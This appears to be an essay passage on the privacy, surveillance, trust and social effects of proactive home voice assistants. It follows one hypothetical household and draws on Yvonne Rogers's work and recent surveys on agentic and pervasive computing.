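The microphone picks up speech, but also coughing, the television and arguments. When a small program on the device detects a wake word, the device sends whatever follows to the company's servers, where larger models interpret the request. *Proactive Computing* describes this as a general trade-off. Processing on the device is the most private option, and moving the work outwards to a phone, a local server or the cloud usually brings more computing power and less privacy.

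A single request to set a timer reveals very little, but a year of timers, heating changes and orders could show when the family eats and sleeps, when the house is empty, and perhaps that somebody is ill. The company receives the requests, the heating and shopping firms receive some of them, and Tom can read the history on his phone, but nobody asked Rosa whether she agreed to this.

### Privacy

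How much data a system needs depends on its purpose. For example, an assistant that turns the heating down when the house is empty has to detect whether anyone is home.

Language models add to this because developers give them a store of past events. Without one, a model retains nothing from one session to the next. *Towards Pervasive Distributed Agentic Generative AI* surveys agents, systems that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks. One agent in the survey keeps a full history of its user's interactions, along with summaries that gradually build a picture of that person's preferences. In the kitchen, such a store could hold Nadia's questions about a medical symptom long after she has forgotten asking them.

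Engineers have several ways to limit what data leaves the house. SpeziLLM, a system in the survey, runs sensitive healthcare tasks on trusted machines nearby and sends less critical work to the cloud. In federated learning, each device trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends back only the changed model, which a server averages with the others. One project uses this method to train phone agents on people's instructions, actions and screenshots, none of which leave the phone. Secure aggregation adds further protection by letting the server compute the average without inspecting any single contribution.

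These methods are valuable against a company that would otherwise collect everything, but they do much less to prevent inferences. A model that has learned the sound of an illness from a million kitchens can recognise it in Nadia's kitchen, even if she never contributed a recording. The methods also leave the history on Tom's phone unchanged.

They also do not help Rosa, who has agreed to nothing. *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security* (2026), which proposes how to design smart environments that people can trust, draws on several studies of bystanders in smart homes. It also cites a report whose title describes most people as "privacy pragmatists", who will sometimes give up privacy for other benefits. That may describe Nadia, who gets hands-free timers in return for her data, but it does not fit Rosa, who gets no benefit and could refuse only by giving up the job or asking her employers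 to unplug the device.

### Surveillance

From his office, Tom can see when the front door opened and what Nadia asked the assistant for. This hardly matters if he is a considerate partner, but if he is controlling, the assistant has given him a new way to check on her. A security engineer would find nothing wrong, since Tom is the authorised user and has the right password.

In 2022, Strohmayer, Bellini and Slupska proposed a move from security to safety, and Nadia's position shows why it matters. Security is mostly about keeping out people who have no right to use a system, while safety is about preventing harm to anyone, including harm by people who do have that right. A team designing for safety would have to ask what Tom could do to Nadia. It might let each adult delete their own requests, or let Nadia disconnect from the account without alerting him.

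Safety is the harder standard to meet, because engineers can test whether a stranger can get past a password but cannot easily tell from the way a husband uses an app whether he is worried or jealous. People also tend to justify monitoring on safety grounds. The researchers who put sensors in residents' beds at the care home that troubled Rogers in 2006 meant well. Designers therefore have to ask whose safety a feature serves and who decides.

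Rogers's Oxford lecture included a surveillance system, though she presented it as a tool for thinking. Compliance officers at banks and exchanges look for market abuse, such as placing a very large order to move a price and then cancelling it. Software flags suspicious patterns, and the officers close most of the alerts as innocent. To investigate the rest, they search emails, texts and news, and rely on memory for much of what they piece together. A team at the Nasdaq exchange designed a shared digital canvas for this work, with a diagram of who is connected with whom and a tool for building a case. Rogers thought the police would also be interested in it.

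The canvas leaves the judgement to people, as Rogers had long recommended. A human investigator may well notice an innocent explanation that software would miss. But helping investigators work better also makes their surveillance more effective, and the traders whose messages they read gain nothing from the diagram unless it clears them. There are good reasons to accept this in finance, because market abuse has victims and traders know that their employers monitor them. Those reasons would not necessarily apply to a police force that used the same tools on the public.

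### Trust

Nadia has to trust the assistant to be right and the company to behave well, and she could easily be wrong about just one of them.

Rogers was concerned about over-reliance. In the lecture she mentioned research on AI systems that explain their answers, which found that people could rely on the explanations so heavily that they missed the systems' errors. This finding complicates the recommendation in *Proactive Computing* to use explanations as one way to make people comfortable with systems that act unasked. An explanation can evidently make people trust a system more without giving them better reason to. The problem may get worse as systems improve, because people who rarely see errors get little practice in spotting them.

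She suggested slowing people down. She and her colleagues had studied phishing, in which a fraudulent message tricks somebody into clicking a link, and she admitted that she had fallen for such a message the week before. An agent that asked "are you sure?" and pointed out something to check might prevent the mistake. In the kitchen, the assistant could read back the dose before answering a question about medicine. People may learn to say yes without listening, so such a prompt probably works only if it is rare.

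*Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security* is about the second kind of trust. As its title suggests, the idea is to base protection on what people can understand from the physical device. Rosa cannot inspect the company's software, but she can see a cover over a camera and does not have to trust anyone's account of what the cover does. A warning light is less convincing if the same software controls both the light and the microphone.

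Trust is difficult to measure. *Proactive Computing* cites a review of 116 approaches, including questionnaires, observed behaviour and physiological signals. A company could raise its system's score on many of these by giving it a friendlier voice, so a high score is poor evidence that the system deserves trust.

### Social impact

By 2022 Rogers was describing what people might lose by relying on satellite navigation. She and a student had asked 28 people to walk an unfamiliar route through London, some with a phone map that moved as they walked and some with a printed copy. The student followed each participant and took notes. A week later, the participants tried to recognise pictures from the route and drew a map of it.

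The phone users recognised more street views, apparently because they had spent more time looking around. Their sketches tended to be a single line with remarks such as "posh houses", whereas the paper users drew more crossroads and placed them more accurately. Other differences in what the two groups recognised, including shops and landmarks, were not significant. Rogers acknowledged that such a study is hard to control outdoors. Still, the study usefully corrects the claim that phones simply make people's minds lazy, because each group remembered something the other had missed.

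She also described a voice agent meant to make people think harder. As teams looked at graphs of obesity rates, the agent asked questions such as what might have caused a sudden rise. A student secretly played the agent, sending a prompt when a team had overlooked a pattern and had been silent for at least three seconds. The prompts led the teams to suggest more hypotheses and to focus on causes. This is encouraging, although the additional hypotheses were not necessarily better.

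An automatic version of this agent would have to follow the whole conversation, as the student did. It would need at least as much data as the kitchen assistant, and probably more, since it could not wait for a wake word. Rogers's preference for helping people think therefore does not resolve the privacy problem, and some of her own designs make it harder to resolve.

Her work on human-centred AI shows the same preference. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025) quotes her as defining its goal as "designing AI systems that enhance human capacities". The paper also quotes a call for papers that uses the term more broadly, to mean putting human behaviour and experience at the centre of AI research. This broader definition includes using psychologists' methods to study neural networks, which does not necessarily enhance human capacities.

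Two years after her "new zeitgeist" commentary, Rogers returned to the subject in her Wheeler Lecture. In its abstract, in the University of Cambridge's *Supercharging the human mind with AI* (2024), she described responsible AI (AI that is reliable, competent and trustworthy) as a core part of human-centred AI. Her own vision, which she called "more radical", is of "supertools" that prompt people, argue against them and act as sparring partners to get them past the barriers to creative ideas.

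This goal is attractive for the person using the tool, though it less clearly addresses the societal problems that give the phase its name. A supertool might help Nadia question a diagnosis or plan a better week, but Rosa would still be working within range of its microphone. *Proactive Computing* raises a related fairness problem, since models that learn from a limited population may work badly for people with different bodies, cultures or habits. An assistant might understand Tom but not Nadia's mother, who would then have to ask him to turn up the heating.

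Rogers has since become more openly uncertain about her own discipline. In *Human-Centred AI or AI-Enabled HCI?*, presented at a conference in Barcelona in April 2026, Rogers, Churchill and colleagues (2026) asked their audience to weigh the merits and dangers of generative AI taking over work people used to do by "hand and head". Their abstract describes human-computer interaction as "facing a crisis" over how and when to use AI in its own research, as researchers who had advised others about dependence on machines now had to decide how much of their own thinking to hand over.

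### Problems that researchers still call unsolved

*Proactive Computing* puts the gap between prediction and action first among the technical problems. The assistant may correctly predict that Nadia is stressed, but the prediction doesn't determine whether it should suggest a rest, dim the lights or keep quiet. The survey lists five degrees of independence. In a kitchen, for example, the assistant could mention that the milk is running out, suggest buying more, ask permission to order it, order it unasked, or send a robot to fetch it. For decisions that matter, the survey recommends that systems ask for confirmation and let people overrule them. This accepts much of Rogers's 2006 case against surroundings that act for people, although the survey still supports having systems handle routine chores in advance.

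Its evidence that people want systems to anticipate their routine needs is weak. It infers this from a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn in which 75 per cent of knowledge workers said they used AI at work. But people who open a chatbot choose when to ask, so the figure shows demand for help on request. The survey also notes that American workers are more worried than hopeful about AI in the workplace.

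Personalisation conflicts with privacy because an assistant has to learn about a person to suit them. Federated learning and similar methods reduce the conflict, but *Proactive Computing* still calls the balance between personalisation, privacy and robustness an open challenge. *Towards Pervasive Distributed Agentic Generative AI* lists privacy, architecture and energy use among the main limitations of agents. Its proposed framework emphasises "security", although three years earlier Strohmayer, Bellini and Slupska had wanted the field to move beyond that word.

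Responsibility is probably the least settled of these problems. If the assistant unlocks the door for the wrong person, the fault could lie with the device maker, the model developer, the firm that runs the service, the network operator or Tom, who chose the settings. *Proactive Computing* points out that spreading the work across several companies' machines makes it harder to assign blame.

The field also has no standard way to test whether such a system works well. Accuracy is not enough, because an accurate prediction can still lead to an unwelcome interruption. The survey recommends also measuring how often a system intervenes wrongly, how much it annoys people and how much private information it exposes. Recent calls for papers from IEEE Pervasive Computing show some movement in this direction. One is for work on AI agents in everyday surroundings and on evaluation that goes beyond traditional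 metrics. Another, for a summer 2026 issue, is about the climate crisis, so the magazine is pursuing social problems alongside more capable systems.

### Whether better design is enough

Most of these remedies assume that the people who build a system want it to collect less, or are at least free to make it do so. A company that earns money from advertising has a reason to infer as much as possible about Nadia. A designer who proposes forgetting her requests is proposing to reduce the company's income, and no interface can change that. On this view, the real remedies are laws about what companies may collect and who pays for the harm, and research on better prompts is a distraction.

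The history of the field supports this objection. Twenty years after Weiser's warning about marketing firms, a 2011 article in the field's own magazine, IEEE Pervasive Computing, called ubiquitous advertising "the killer application for the 21st century" (cited in *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, 2025). Researchers also depend on large companies for much of what they build with. According to dblp, the issue containing Rogers's article opened with a column by Marc Langheinrich called "Standing on the Platforms of Giants".

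Rogers's Oxford lecture does not really meet the objection. She ended it with two films about glasses that lay digital images over the world, one a dystopia of sensory overload and the other a promotional film by the technology company Snap about artists using its glasses. She responded to the first by saying that "you just have to take your glasses off". That works for someone who chooses to wear them, but it doesn't help a passer-by whom the glasses may be recording or a worker whose employer requires her to wear them.

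A better reply for someone who shares her approach is that laws depend on design to have much effect. A right to refuse recording does little for Rosa if nothing in the kitchen shows her that a microphone is there. If the assistant handles a request on the device and then deletes it, the company has nothing to sell, leak or hand over to a court. Regulators can check a switch that cuts a microphone's power far more easily than a promise in a privacy policy. *Proactive Computing* combines design and law by calling for local processing and for rules on responsibility, audits and how long companies keep data.

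Design research can also identify harms before lawmakers recognize them. Rogers's imaginary diet monitor led people to talk about the strain of deceiving others, which a privacy lawyer might not have thought to ask about. A study of real kitchens that included people like Rosa as well as people like Nadia could identify harms from voice assistants, giving legislators something more specific to address than a general unease about being watched.

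This reply shows that design is necessary, but not that it is enough. A company that fits a microphone switch this year can leave it out of next year's model to save money, and only a law or the loss of many customers would stop it.
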